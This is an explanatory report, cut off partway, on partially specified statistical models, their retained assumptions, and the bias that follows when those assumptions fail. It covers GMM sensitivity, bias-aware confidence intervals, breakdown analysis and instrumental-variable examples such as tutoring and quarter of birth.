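# Partially specified models and what happens when their remaining assumptions fail

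## What a partially specified model is

A partially specified model is a statistical model that specifies a few features of how data arise and leaves the rest open. A forecaster might assume that average electricity demand rises in a straight line with temperature, and leave open how individual days scatter around that average. The specified features are the model's retained assumptions, and the results depend on them. A method built on such a model has to work however the open part is filled in, even in the worst case. Econometricians did much of the early work on these models because they rarely trusted a complete description of an economy. Statisticians and machine learning researchers use versions of the idea to protect their results against errors in their models.

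### Basic terms

A distribution assigns probabilities to the values that a quantity can take. Draws from a distribution are independent when the outcome of one carries no information about the next, as with repeated rolls of a die. A statistical model is a family of distributions, and its parameters are the numbers that pick out one member. The normal (bell-curve) family has two parameters, a centre and a spread. A model is well specified if the true distribution belongs to the family and misspecified if it does not. Cosma Shalizi's notebook entry *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) gives these definitions and adds that there are very few situations in which we can justifiably believe a model is well specified. Armstrong's *Misspecification in Econometrics* (2025) uses "misspecified" more broadly, to include a model that fits the data but whose parameter no longer means what the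 researcher wants it to mean, such as the effect of a policy.

In machine learning, the loss on one example measures how wrong a prediction was, often as the squared difference from the truth. A predictor's risk is its average loss over a distribution. Nobody sees the whole distribution, so ordinary training instead minimizes the average loss on the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). ERM is sensible when the training examples come from the same distribution as the examples the predictor will be used on. Distribution shift is any difference between these two distributions.

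A moment is the average of a function of the data over a distribution, such as the mean of x or the mean of x times y. An assumption about one moment leaves most of the distribution unrestricted, so moments are well suited to partially specified models.

The last term is identification. A parameter is identified if the assumptions, together with unlimited data, would fix it at a single value. Tjalling Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split inference into two steps, from the observations to the distribution behind them, and from that distribution to the parameters of economic behavior. The identification problem arises in the second step, so more data reduce sampling error but cannot solve it.

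### A regression with one assumption about the noise

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrate partial specification with a variant of linear regression:

y = ⟨w, x⟩ + v, with E[v | x] = 0.

Here y is the outcome, x is a list of inputs, w is a list of unknown weights, and ⟨w, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the inputs. The noise v is the outcome minus that sum. E stands for an average, and the condition E[v | x] = 0 means that the noise averages to zero among all cases with the same x. The condition does not specify the shape of the noise's distribution. The noise might equal +9 one time in ten and −1 otherwise, or it might be small on cold days and large on hot ones.

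This one condition is enough to identify w. With a single input, multiply both sides by x and average:

E[xy] = w E[x²] + E[xv].

For every fixed value of x the noise averages to zero, so x times the noise does too, and the last term disappears. That leaves w = E[xy] / E[x²], a ratio of two moments that we could compute exactly with unlimited data. With several inputs, the same step gives one equation per weight, and the equations have a single solution unless some input is an exact weighted sum of the others. The only other assumption about the noise is that the averages exist, which excludes noise with extremely heavy tails. Replacing the true averages with sample averages gives ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, which is equivalent to ERM with squared loss.

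The same weights remain the best ones when the distribution of x changes. Suppose someone predicts with other weights u. The risk is then

E[(y − ⟨u, x⟩)²] = E[v²] + E[⟨w − u, x⟩²].

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, twice the average of v⟨w − u, x⟩, which vanishes for the same reason as before. E[v²] does not depend on u, and the remaining term has its minimum, zero, when u equals w. This holds whether x comes from winter days or summer days, provided that the noise still averages to zero at each x. *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data* (2019) includes this condition in its definition of a correctly specified model, which requires zero-mean noise under any distribution of x. It notes that most specification tests require this only on the training data.

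The best linear prediction may still be poor. If the noise grows with temperature, E[v²] is larger on hot days, and no choice of weights can reduce it. Finite data add further error. For inputs of length at most one and bounded noise, *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) bounds the squared gap between least-squares predictions and those of the true weights. On the training distribution, the gap shrinks in proportion to d/n, for d inputs and n examples. On a new distribution, it can be up to 1/λ times as large, where λ is the mean square of the training inputs along the direction in which they vary least. A forecaster who has seen almost no variation in humidity will estimate its weight poorly, and will therefore predict less accurately in a humid year.

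### When the true relation is curved

Suppose y = x² exactly, and a researcher fits a straight line with an intercept. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the covariance of x and x² is 1/4 − 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/12, and the variance of x is also 1/12. The slope of the best line is the covariance divided by the variance, which is 1. The line passes through the averages, 1/2 and 1/3, so it is y = x − 1/6. If x is uniform between 1 and 2 instead, the same calculation gives y = 3x − 13/6. At x = 2, the first line predicts 1.83 and the second predicts 3.83, while the true value is 4.

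The researcher would see no problem in the usual summaries of fit. Between 0 and 1, the line x − 1/6 accounts for 15/16 of the variance of y, and its mean squared error is 1/180. Between 1 and 2, the same line's mean squared error is 241/180, which is 241 times as large, although a different straight line would reduce it to 1/180.

The condition that fails is E[v | x] = 0, where v = x² − x + 1/6 is the remainder left by the line x − 1/6. The remainder is +1/6 at both ends of the range from 0 to 1 and −1/12 in the middle. Two weaker moment conditions (equations that set an average to zero) still hold, because v averages to zero over that range, and so does x times v. These two conditions hold for the best line through any data, so they place no restriction on the world. They still fix the slope and intercept at single values, but those values now depend on where the training data lie and change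 when the distribution of x shifts.

Econometricians use the term pseudo-parameter for the value an estimator converges to when its model is false. Armstrong warns that this value may bear no clear relation to what the researcher wanted to know, and gives a simulated example from policy evaluation. Everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff receives a treatment, and researchers interpret a jump in average outcomes at the cutoff as the treatment's effect. The true curve in the simulation has no jump, but straight lines fitted on either side of the cutoff leave a gap of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.096, which is strong evidence of an effect by conventional tests. The standard error measures only sampling noise, so a larger sample would make the false finding look more secure.

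The same distinction between the two cases appears in the literature on covariate shift, where the distribution of x changes but the distribution of y given x stays fixed. If the model contains the true regression function, ordinary training on enough old data also finds the best predictor for the new data. The shift becomes serious when the model is misspecified, as *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) explains. The standard remedy, which that paper credits to Shimodaira (2000), gives more weight to training examples whose x is common in the new distribution. For a misspecified model, the aim is then the best approximation under the new distribution, which is how *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) defines its target. Reweighting cannot help in the quadratic example, because no weighting of points between 0 and 1 produces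 a point between 1 and 2. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the general theory of how shift and misspecification interact is still "fairly immature".

If the data had no noise, the researcher could have seen the curve by plotting the remainders between 0 and 1, but enough noise might have hidden it. A relation can also be straight between 0 and 1 and bend only beyond 1, in which case no check on the training range would help.

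### How it differs from other kinds of model

A fully specified model of the same regression would add a distribution for the noise, such as a normal distribution with constant variance. The model then assigns a probability, called the likelihood, to every possible dataset, and maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameters that make the actual data most probable. With normal noise, this is the same as least squares, so wrongly assuming normality does little harm to the estimate of w. If the researcher instead assumes Laplace noise, which has a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak, maximum likelihood minimizes absolute errors, and the fitted line follows the median outcome at each x instead of the mean. When the noise is really +9 one time in ten and −1 otherwise, its median is −1, and the line will be one unit too low however much data the researcher collects.

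*GMM and Indirect Inference* (Dovonon and Hall, 2015) contrasts partial-information and full-information methods. A partial-information method needs only a moment condition that the true distribution satisfies, while a full-information method needs the distribution itself. Estimates from partial information are usually less precise. When the assumed distribution is correct and the likelihood is tractable, maximum likelihood makes the most efficient use of a large sample.

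A nonparametric model also leaves the regression function unspecified, so y = f(x) + v for some unknown f. Enough data between 0 and 1 would then recover the curve x² on that range, which the straight line could not do. But without further assumptions, those data would put no limit on f(2). Many partially specified models lie between the two. In *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models*, Lars Peter Hansen (2013) describes them as semiparametric, meaning that they combine a short list of parameters of interest with an unrestricted remainder.

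Partial specification differs from partial identification, in which the assumptions leave a range of possible values that no amount of data can narrow. The regression above is partially specified, but it determines w exactly. The economist Charles Manski's work on missing data, which Armstrong reviews, gives a simple example of partial identification. Suppose 80 percent of people respond to a survey and 60 percent of those say yes. If whether people respond is unrelated to their answer, the share of yes in the whole population is 60 percent. Without that assumption, the 20 percent who didn't respond might all say no or all say yes, so the share is between 48 and 68 percent.

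In the quadratic example, the researcher can likewise give up linearity and assume only that the slope of f changes by at most 2 per unit of x. With unlimited data between 0 and 1, the researcher learns that f(1) is 1 and that the slope there is 2, so f(2) must lie between 2 and 4. The true value is 4, the top of this range, so a slightly lower bound on the change in slope would have given a range that excluded it.

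Battey (2019), in *Partially specified models and nuisance parameters*, uses "partially specified" both for models that describe only the aspects of direct concern and for regressions in which a few of many candidate variables matter but nobody knows which. This report uses the phrase only in the first sense.

### From econometrics to machine learning

Partially specified models were in use before they had that name. *The History of IV Regression* traces one branch of the practice to Wright's 1928 book on tariffs, which estimated the slope of a supply curve using a variable that shifts demand but not supply. The book gave two derivations, one using a single equation and the other using the whole system of supply and demand.

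By the 1940s economists were describing whole economies as systems of equations, each with its own random disturbance. In *Estimation of the Parameters of a Single Equation in a Complete System*, Anderson and Rubin (1949) showed how to estimate one equation of such a system if the researcher knows that some of its coefficients are zero. They also derived a test of whether those coefficients are zero, an early check on a retained assumption. Their derivation assumed that the disturbances were normal. A year later they dropped this assumption for the large-sample results in *The Asymptotic Properties of Estimates of the Parameters of a Single Equation*.

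In *The Estimation of Economic Relationships using Instrumental Variables*, Sargan (1958) worked with instruments, variables that affect the outcome only through the cause under study. He derived the large-sample errors of the estimates and considered how to choose instruments when there are more than the method needs. Arellano (2001), in *Sargan's Instrumental Variable Estimation and GMM*, connects this work to the generalized method of moments, the general framework for estimation from moment conditions that Hansen published in 1982.

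Hansen wanted to study how asset prices relate to the wider economy before anyone had a credible model of the whole economy. Hansen's method let a researcher write down how investors value risky payoffs and leave the rest out. In the Nobel lecture, Hansen places the method in a tradition of "doing something without having to do everything" and claims a form of robustness for it, because mistakes in how one might complete the model cannot affect the result. Mistakes in the part the researcher did write down can still affect it. The standard theory of the method's precision assumes that the stated relation holds exactly for some value of the parameters. Hansen and Kenneth Singleton tested one such relation, based on a common description of consumers' preferences, and rejected it.

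Amodei and colleagues brought the idea into AI safety in a discussion of distribution shift. They consider a system with plenty of labeled training data but few or no labels from the distribution it encounters in use. They want it to perform well often and to recognize when it is performing badly. They argue that methods that assume a well-specified model are hard to rely on here because nature is often more complicated than the model family. They are more concerned about the covariate shift assumption, which is strong and untestable, so a system that depends on it can fail silently.

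Amodei and colleagues base their alternative on the software engineering idea of a contract, a statement of the conditions under which a component works as promised. They regard the implicit contract of most machine learning systems as extremely brittle, since it promises good performance only if the training and test distributions are identical. With a partially specified model, the two distributions need to match only on the pieces that the model specifies. One application is unsupervised risk estimation, which means estimating a model's risk from unlabeled data. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, do this without a full model of the data. A grant proposal on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, combines moment-based learning with tests during operation that would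 detect a failed assumption and trigger a fallback.

In the regression example, the new contract is not strictly weaker than the contract of identical distributions, although Amodei and colleagues describe the new contracts as weaker. The new contract permits any change in the distribution of x but requires the linear relation to hold for every value x may take. The contract of identical distributions does not require linearity. For example, the line x − 1/6 keeps its small error on y = x² as long as x stays uniform between 0 and 1. Because each contract covers cases that the other excludes, a designer has to judge which kind of failure is more likely.

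Most work on these models had come from econometrics, and Amodei and colleagues did not know whether the models could scale to the complex problems of modern machine learning or were limited to simple situations and conservative predictions. The linear regression is a simple situation, with a few weights and a relation short enough to write down. The range from 2 to 4 for f(2) is a conservative prediction because it contains the true value but is too wide for many decisions.

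## How brittleness is defined and measured

A method is brittle if a small violation of one of its retained assumptions causes a large error, usually without warning. To measure brittleness, a researcher has to work out how much error a violation of a given size would cause and whether the data would show that something was wrong.

### Sampling error, bias and conservatism

Suppose a researcher estimates an average from n independent observations with standard deviation 1, so the standard error is 1/√n. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Its coverage is the percentage of samples in which it contains the true value, which is 95% if the assumptions hold.

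Now suppose a false assumption makes the estimate 0.05 too high on average. With 100 observations, the standard error is 0.1, so the bias is half a standard error and coverage is still about 92%. With 10,000 observations, the standard error is 0.01, so the bias is five standard errors and coverage is about 0.1%. The larger sample reduces the estimate's typical error from about 0.11 to 0.05, but it also makes the interval a tenth as wide. Because the interval is still centred near too high a value, it almost never contains the true value.

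More data reduces sampling error but not the bias. A separate problem, conservatism, arises when researchers guard against violations that are absent or smaller than they feared. At n = 10,000, allowing for a bias of up to 0.05 in either direction requires an interval about 3.4 times as wide as the ordinary one. If the true bias is zero, the extra width is unnecessary. The wider interval is still correct, but it may be too wide to settle the question.

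### The sensitivity formula

For methods based on moment conditions, we can derive how the size of the error depends on the size of the violation. Let g(θ) be the list of averages that the model sets to zero, and let θ₀ be the true parameter. The model assumes g(θ₀) = 0, but suppose that g(θ₀) = c. With unlimited data, the generalized method of moments (GMM) picks the θ that minimizes g(θ)′Wg(θ), where the matrix W weights the moments and the prime turns a column into a row.

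Near the true value the moments change almost in a straight line, so g(θ) ≈ c + G(θ − θ₀), where G contains the slopes of the moments with respect to the parameters. At the minimum, G′Wg(θ) = 0. Substituting the straight line into this equation and solving gives

θ − θ₀ ≈ −(G′WG)⁻¹G′Wc.

The formula is exact when the moments are linear in θ. With one moment and one parameter, the weights cancel and the formula reduces to −c/G. In the one-input regression of the previous section, the moment is E[x(y − wx)], its slope is G = −E[x²], and the violation is c = E[xv]. The error in the weight is therefore E[xv]/E[x²].

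A nearly flat moment magnifies a small violation, because the parameter has to move a long way to bring the moment back to zero. If c is 0.05, a slope of −1 produces an error of 0.05 and a slope of −0.01 produces an error of 5. The flat slope magnifies sampling noise by the same factor, which gives the researcher some protection in small samples. If the moment has standard deviation 1, the standard error with a slope of −0.01 is 10 at n = 100, and nobody would trust the estimate. At n = 1,000,000 the standard error is 0.1, so the estimate looks precise but is still wrong by 5. The slope changes the size of the error but not the ratio of bias to standard error, so the coverage figures are the same as in the first example.

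The size of c depends on its units, so whether it is small has to be judged against a benchmark. One benchmark is the standard deviation of the moment, and another is a violation the researcher can describe in practical terms, such as a direct effect of ten dollars on monthly income.

In *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments*, Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) call the matrix −(G′WG)⁻¹G′W the sensitivity of the estimator. As Armstrong recounts, they want researchers to publish it with their estimates so that readers can multiply it by whatever violation they find plausible.

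The weights matter when there are more moments than parameters. Suppose two surveys measure the same average, θ, and responses again have standard deviation 1. The small survey has 2,500 respondents and no bias, and the large survey has 10,000 respondents and an upward bias of 0.1. Each survey supplies one moment, its mean minus θ, with a slope of −1. By the formula, the total bias is then a weighted average of 0 and 0.1. Equal weights give a bias of 0.05. The weights that minimize sampling error put four-fifths of the weight on the large survey, which raises the bias to 0.08, about nine times the standard error of 0.009. These weights, which textbooks call efficient, are efficient only if both moment conditions hold.

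### Violations that leave no trace

A researcher with these two surveys has some warning, because the surveys differ by 0.1, the standard error of the difference is 0.022, and a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. Hansen's J-test generalizes this comparison to models with more moment conditions than parameters. It checks whether any single set of parameter values brings all the sample moments close enough to zero.

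If both surveys are 0.05 too high, however, the value θ₀ + 0.05 satisfies both conditions exactly, so the J-test rejects no more often than it does by chance, no matter how much data there is. The same problem arises for any violation that a change in the parameters could have produced.

Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, distinguish two kinds of misspecification. A model is statistically misspecified if no parameter value fits the distribution of the data. It is econometrically misspecified if the true parameter, paired with that distribution, violates the model. Every statistically misspecified model is also econometrically misspecified, but a model can fit the data perfectly and still give the wrong answer. This is a particular danger when there are exactly as many moment conditions as parameters, as in ordinary least squares, because some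 parameter value will then usually satisfy all the conditions and the J-test cannot detect the misspecification.

Even when a test is possible, researchers seldom report one. Andrews and colleagues examined 36 papers published in the *American Economic Review* between 2020 and 2024 that used GMM or related methods. Twenty-two had more moment conditions than parameters, and only 3 of those reported a J-test or its statistic. Nineteen of the 22 included an informal check, often a plot of the model's moments against those in the data. Kaido, in *Discussion*, suggests some reasons why researchers neglect the test. A rejection gives little guidance on how to repair the model, and a pass does not show that the model is correct.

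### Local and global misspecification

Misspecification is global if the violation c stays fixed as the sample grows, and local if c equals b/√n for some fixed b, so that the violation shrinks at the same rate as the standard error. In the opening example, the bias of 0.05 at n = 100 becomes 0.5/√n under local misspecification. The bias is then half a standard error at every sample size, so coverage stays at about 92% instead of falling to zero.

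Local misspecification assumes that violations of the model's assumptions shrink as the sample grows, although collecting more data does not make an assumption truer. Armstrong and Kolesár (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis using Approximate Moment Condition Models*, treat it as a mathematical device and judge it by how well it approximates the behaviour of estimates in the sample at hand. This requires the violation to be small relative to sampling uncertainty. The device represents a common situation in which the researcher cannot tell from the data whether the model is right. Kline (2026), in *Repairing Locally Misspecified GMM*, notes that the power of the J-test does not grow with the sample under local misspecification, whereas it generally does under global misspecification.

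Local analysis is also much easier. Bonhomme and Weidner (2018) adopt it in *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* because it lets them replace complicated models with straight-line approximations, like the one behind the sensitivity formula. Conventional standard errors also remain valid, so only the bias needs correcting.

Andrews and colleagues apply local analysis to find a new use for the J-statistic. They show that, in large samples, a researcher who can choose the weights freely can get an estimate at least √J standard errors away from any hypothesized value. If √J exceeds 1.96, the researcher can reject any hypothesis at the usual 5% level. They obtained J-statistics for ten specifications from six of the papers. √J was above 1.96 in four of the ten, but only one was rejected by the J-test at the 5% level, so a specification can pass the test even when its conclusion depends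 heavily on the weights.

Under global misspecification, different weights lead to different pseudo-parameters. In the two-survey example, more data would bring the estimate closer to a value that is 0.05 or 0.08 too high, depending on the weights. Andrews and colleagues conclude that it no longer makes sense to call one weighting more efficient than another, because the two estimate different things. The usual GMM standard errors are also wrong. Andrews and colleagues recommend robust versions, but none of the 36 papers appeared to use the analytic form. Robust standard errors measure the noise around the pseudo-parameter, so they don't bring the interval closer to the true value.

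For a modest sample and a trusted model, local analysis is a good guide to how much an undetected violation could matter. With very large datasets, sampling error is too small to mask an ordinary bias, so the global analysis, which is the one that shows the drop from 92% to 0.1%, is usually more relevant.

### Expanding the model and widening the interval

The main repair is to allow a bounded violation of an exact assumption. Instead of assuming that c = 0, the researcher assumes only that c is no larger than some number M. Armstrong calls this the expanded-model approach and traces versions of it through robust statistics, nonparametric regression and partial identification. The researcher expands the original model until it is defensible as correct, then judges every estimator and interval by its performance across the expanded model. The quantity of interest must keep its meaning in the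 expanded model, so if the original parameter was the effect of a policy, the expanded model must still define that effect.

The worst-case bias is the largest bias that any permitted violation could cause. For GMM, it is calculated by applying the sensitivity formula to the permitted c that moves the estimate furthest. The simplest valid interval adds the worst-case bias to the usual margin of error. In the example at n = 10,000, its half-width is 0.05 + 1.96 × 0.01, or about 0.07.

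A slightly shorter interval also works, because the bias cannot be large in both directions at once. Armstrong and Kolesár replace 1.96 with a critical value that depends on the ratio of the worst-case bias to the standard error. This critical value is 1.96 when the ratio is zero, 2.18 when it is one half, and about 6.6 when it is five. Econometricians call both kinds of interval bias-aware. The table compares the shorter kind with ordinary intervals when the true bias and the researcher's bound on it are both 0.05.

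| Observations | Half-width, ordinary interval | Coverage, ordinary interval | Half-width, bias-aware interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 92% | 0.218 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 65% | 0.102 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.066 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | almost 0% | 0.052 |

The bias-aware interval covers the truth at least 95% of the time in every row, and its half-width never falls below 0.05. After the first few thousand observations, the researcher gains little from more of the same data and would do better to look for evidence that justifies a smaller bound.

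The figures in the top row also occur in local linear regression, a widely used method that estimates a curve at a point by fitting a line to nearby data. The curve's bend introduces some bias. Armstrong reports that ignoring this bias, as is usual, gives coverage of 92.1% instead of 95%, and that using a critical value of 2.18 instead of 1.96 restores 95% coverage.

Once the interval has to allow for bias, the best weights change as well. In the two-survey example, suppose the researcher trusts the small survey but thinks the large one could be off by as much as 0.1. The weight on the large survey that minimizes the worst-case mean squared error is then about 0.04, down from 0.8. With that weight, the 10,000 additional responses barely improve on the estimate from the small survey alone. Armstrong and Kolesár applied the same principle to a model of demand for cars. Choosing weights that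 account for possible violations shortened the bias-aware intervals by a factor of three or more, compared with using the conventional weights.

These calculations assume local misspecification, but Armstrong and Kolesár also describe a confidence interval that does not. The researcher subtracts each permitted violation from the moments, computes an ordinary interval, and reports the union of these intervals. The union has the right coverage in large samples even if the violation does not shrink as the sample grows.

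### Who chooses the bound

The bias-aware interval guarantees coverage only for violations up to M. If the true bias in the example were 0.1, the interval built for 0.05 would contain the true value about 0.04% of the time at n = 10,000. Someone has to choose M, and a way to choose it from the data would be useful.

Armstrong and Kolesár prove that an interval valid for every violation up to a cautious M cannot become much shorter when the violation happens to be small. If the set of permitted violations is convex and symmetric around zero, even a 95% interval designed to be short only when there is no violation must, in that case, have at least 71.7% of the expected length of theirs. The two surveys that share a bias of 0.05 show why. Their data look just like data from two unbiased surveys, so an interval that became short for unbiased surveys would also become short for the biased pair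 and miss the true value.

Data can still provide a lower bound on the error. When the surveys differ by 0.1 with a standard error of 0.022, we can be 95% confident that at least one of them is off by about 0.03 or more. Armstrong and Kolesár recommend reporting this minimum as a check that the chosen M is not too small. Armstrong says placebo tests, which estimate a policy's effect where no policy changed, also provide only a lower bound. A nonzero result shows that the model is wrong by at least some amount, but a zero result doesn't show that it is right where the policy did change.

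An upper bound on the size of the violation needs a further assumption. Studies of cause and effect often set this bound by assuming that unmeasured variables distort the estimate in some stated proportion to the measured ones. Bonhomme and Weidner set it by how hard the violation would be to detect, using the probability that a statistical test would confuse the original model with an alternative. This puts very different models on a common scale. But violations become easier to detect as the sample grows, so the bound tightens even if the actual violation stays the same. Armstrong adds that bounds based on the statistical distance between distributions may not correspond to what an economist would consider a plausible failure.

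Kline tries to estimate the violations from the data by assuming that they are exchangeable, meaning that there is no reason to expect a larger violation in one moment than in another. A common shift then affects all the moments equally, while an error in the parameter moves each moment in proportion to its slope. With many moments and varied slopes, a researcher can separate the two and subtract the estimated bias. This would fail in the two-survey example because both slopes are −1. Kline applied the method to a well-known study of schooling and wages that used season of birth as an instrument. The correction moved the estimates towards those of ordinary least squares and made them less sensitive to the choice of control variables, but the standard errors grew. Researchers must still use judgement to scale the moments so that exchangeability is plausible.

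Kaido considers the choice of bound still hard to formalize and suggests basing it on the decision the estimate will inform. For example, a regulator who would act the same way for any effect above 0.1 needs only a bound tight enough to show that the effect exceeds 0.1.

### The smallest violation that overturns a conclusion

A researcher who cannot defend any particular M can report the smallest M at which the conclusion fails, as Armstrong and Kolesár recommend. In Armstrong's simulated policy study, where straight lines produced a false effect of 0.39, the bias-aware interval first includes zero when the permitted bias reaches about 0.23. Readers would then have to judge whether the true curve could bend enough near the cutoff to cause a bias that large. In this simulation, it did. A larger sample would raise this bias threshold towards the estimate but not beyond it.

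Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, develop a general method for working back from a conclusion to the weakest assumptions that would support it, given the data. When two assumptions are in doubt, they plot the permitted violation of one against the permitted violation of the other. The combinations that still support the conclusion form the robust region, and its edge is the breakdown frontier. A stronger claim has a smaller robust region. Because the frontier is an estimate, they draw a confidence band below it to avoid overstating how much violation the conclusion can withstand.

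One application examines how having been a child soldier affected later wages in northern Uganda, and in particular what share of people earned more as a result. The answer depends on two assumptions, random assignment and rank invariance. Random assignment means that among people with similar recorded characteristics, those who became soldiers would otherwise have had the same range of wages as those who did not. Rank invariance means that each person would hold the same place in the wage ranking either way. Weak claims about the share still held when both assumptions failed at once. Some stronger claims still held under sizeable failures of rank invariance, but not necessarily of random assignment. A researcher who wanted to support the stronger claims would therefore do best to study how people became soldiers.

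The smallest violation that would overturn a conclusion measures the brittleness of that conclusion alone, and a single study can contain both sturdy and fragile conclusions. It doesn't measure how likely a violation that large is. A threshold of 0.23 would be reassuring where biases rarely exceed 0.05 and worrying where they often reach 0.5.

Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, apply similar reasoning to the data. They compute the smallest share of observations that someone would have to alter to move an estimate by a chosen amount or reverse a test. *Breakdown Analysis for Instrumental Variables with Binary Outcomes* (2025) applies Masten and Poirier's approach to studies with an instrument and a yes-or-no outcome. It relaxes the assumption that the instrument is independent of everything else that affects the outcome. A breakdown point of 1, the highest possible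 value, means the conclusion holds however badly that assumption fails.

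## Moment conditions and instrumental variables

The generalized method of moments (GMM) produces an estimate from a short list of moment conditions. Economists and political scientists often use it with instruments to estimate the effect of a cause that was not randomly assigned. The estimate then depends on the assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through that cause.

### From moment conditions to an estimate

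Suppose a researcher wants to know how much tutoring raises test scores. Let y be a student's score and d the amount of tutoring, both in standard deviations from the average, with

y = τd + ε.

τ is the effect of tutoring, and ε is everything else that affects the score. Motivated students seek out more tutoring and would score higher even without it, so d and ε are correlated. Suppose the true effect is 0.3 and motivation adds 0.2 to the ordinary regression estimate, making it 0.5.

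GMM begins with the choice of moment conditions. The researcher looks for variables that change how much tutoring students get but have no other connection with their scores. Two candidates are how near a student lives to a tutoring centre, z₁, and the size of the discount that the student's school has negotiated, z₂. Both are again in standard deviations from the average, and they are uncorrelated with each other. If neither is related to ε, then

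E[z₁(y − τd)] = 0 and E[z₂(y − τd)] = 0.

The researcher next replaces these expectations with sample averages. Suppose among 10,000 students, nearness has a covariance of 0.08 with scores and 0.1 with tutoring, while the discount has a covariance of 0.12 with scores and 0.2 with tutoring. The two sample moments are then 0.08 − 0.1τ and 0.12 − 0.2τ.

No single value of τ sets both to zero, because nearness requires 0.8 and the discount requires 0.6. The researcher therefore has to weight the two moments. Equal weights minimize sampling error here, provided that ε has the same spread for all students. The last step is to find the τ that minimizes (0.08 − 0.1τ)² + (0.12 − 0.2τ)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

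τ = (0.1 · 0.08 + 0.2 · 0.12) / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.64.

If ε has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 0.045. Two-stage least squares, the usual method for instruments, gives the same answer by predicting tutoring from the two instruments and then regressing scores on predicted tutoring.

With nearness as the only instrument, there is one condition and one unknown, so weights play no role. Solving E[z₁(y − τd)] = 0 gives a ratio of two covariances:

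τ = Cov(z₁, y) / Cov(z₁, d) = 0.08 / 0.1 = 0.8.

The ratio equals the true effect under two assumptions. The first, relevance, is that the instrument is correlated with the cause, so the denominator is not zero. The second, exogeneity, is that the instrument is uncorrelated with ε. Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science*, divide exogeneity into two parts. Nothing that affects the outcome can also influence the instrument, and the instrument must affect the outcome only through the cause. The second part is called the exclusion restriction. Researchers can check relevance in the data, but they cannot directly test exogeneity with a single instrument.

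### When the instrument has an effect of its own

In the tutoring example the true effect is 0.3, yet the estimates are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.64. Both instruments violate the exclusion restriction. Students who live near a tutoring centre also live near the library next door, and families with a discount spend some of the savings on books. To see what this does, write the direct effect of an instrument as γ and its effect on the cause as π:

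y = τd + γz + u, and d = πz + v,

where u and v are unrelated to z. Because z has a variance of 1, its covariance with y is τπ + γ and its covariance with d is π. The ratio is

τ + γ/π.

For nearness, γ is 0.05 and π is 0.1, so the estimate is too high by 0.5. This follows from the sensitivity formula in the previous section, with a violation of γ and a slope of −π. The ordinary regression was off by only 0.2. Nearness would give the better estimate only if its direct effect were smaller than 0.02, and few researchers could rule out an effect of that size by argument alone.

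The usual output would not raise suspicion. The standard error is about 0.1, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 1.0. Researchers also report a first-stage F-statistic, which measures how strongly the instrument predicts the cause relative to sampling noise. Here F is about 100, well above the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. A larger sample would increase F, but the estimate would still be off by 0.5.

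Some researchers regress the outcome on both the cause and the instrument, and take a coefficient near zero on the instrument as evidence for the exclusion restriction. Lal and colleagues describe this test as flawed. In the tutoring example, students who live far from a centre tend to be more motivated than nearby students with the same amount of tutoring, because they made the longer trip. A valid instrument would therefore get a coefficient of about −0.02, and an instrument with a direct effect of 0.02 would get about zero.

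### Season of birth as an instrument for schooling

Angrist and Krueger (1991) estimated the effect of schooling on wages using quarter of birth as the instrument. American laws typically required children to start school in the autumn of the year they turned six and to stay until they turned sixteen. Children born early in the year started at an older age, so they could leave with less schooling. If quarter of birth affects wages only in this way, the effect of a year of school is the wage gap between men born early and late in the year divided by their gap in schooling.

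The gap in schooling is small. Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1995), in *Problems with Instrumental Variables Estimation*, report that quarter of birth explained between 0.01 and 0.02 percent of the variation in schooling. For a single instrument, they compare the large-sample bias of the instrumental estimate with that of ordinary regression:

bias ratio = [corr(z, ε) / corr(d, ε)] / corr(z, d).

An instrument that explains 0.01 to 0.02 percent of the variation in schooling has a correlation with schooling of 0.010 to 0.014. The instrumental estimate is then more biased than the ordinary one if the instrument's correlation with ε exceeds about 1 percent of schooling's correlation with ε. Bound and colleagues present evidence that quarter of birth has a weak relation to wages apart from schooling, but one large enough to matter for the estimates. Buckles and Hungerman (2013) suggest that this is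 partly because disadvantaged families have more of their children in the first quarter.

Bound and colleagues also describe a bias that arises even when the instruments are valid. The researcher has to estimate how the instruments relate to schooling, and in a finite sample this estimate picks up some chance correlations. Predicted schooling then contains a little of the contamination that biased the ordinary regression. The remaining bias is roughly 1/F of the ordinary bias, so about a tenth remains when F is 10 and almost all of it remains when F is near 1. When Bound and colleagues replaced the real quarters of birth with randomly generated ones, they got results much like the originals, although random numbers contain no information about the effect of schooling. This bias shrinks as the sample grows, unlike the bias from a direct effect, but it can still matter in samples of several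 hundred thousand when the instruments are this weak.

According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2014), allowing for differences between mothers does not overturn Angrist and Krueger's conclusions. This helps answer the family background objection, but only for the maternal characteristics that researchers have measured. Because the correlation between the instrument and the cause is only 0.01, quite small unmeasured differences could still matter.

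### How instrumental estimates compare with ordinary ones

Lal and colleagues looked for signs of such errors in political science. They collected all 114 articles that relied on an instrument for a single cause and appeared in three leading journals from 2010 to 2022. For 67 of these articles, which contained 70 separate designs, they could exactly reproduce at least one of the main instrumental estimates. They couldn't replicate most of the rest because data were missing.

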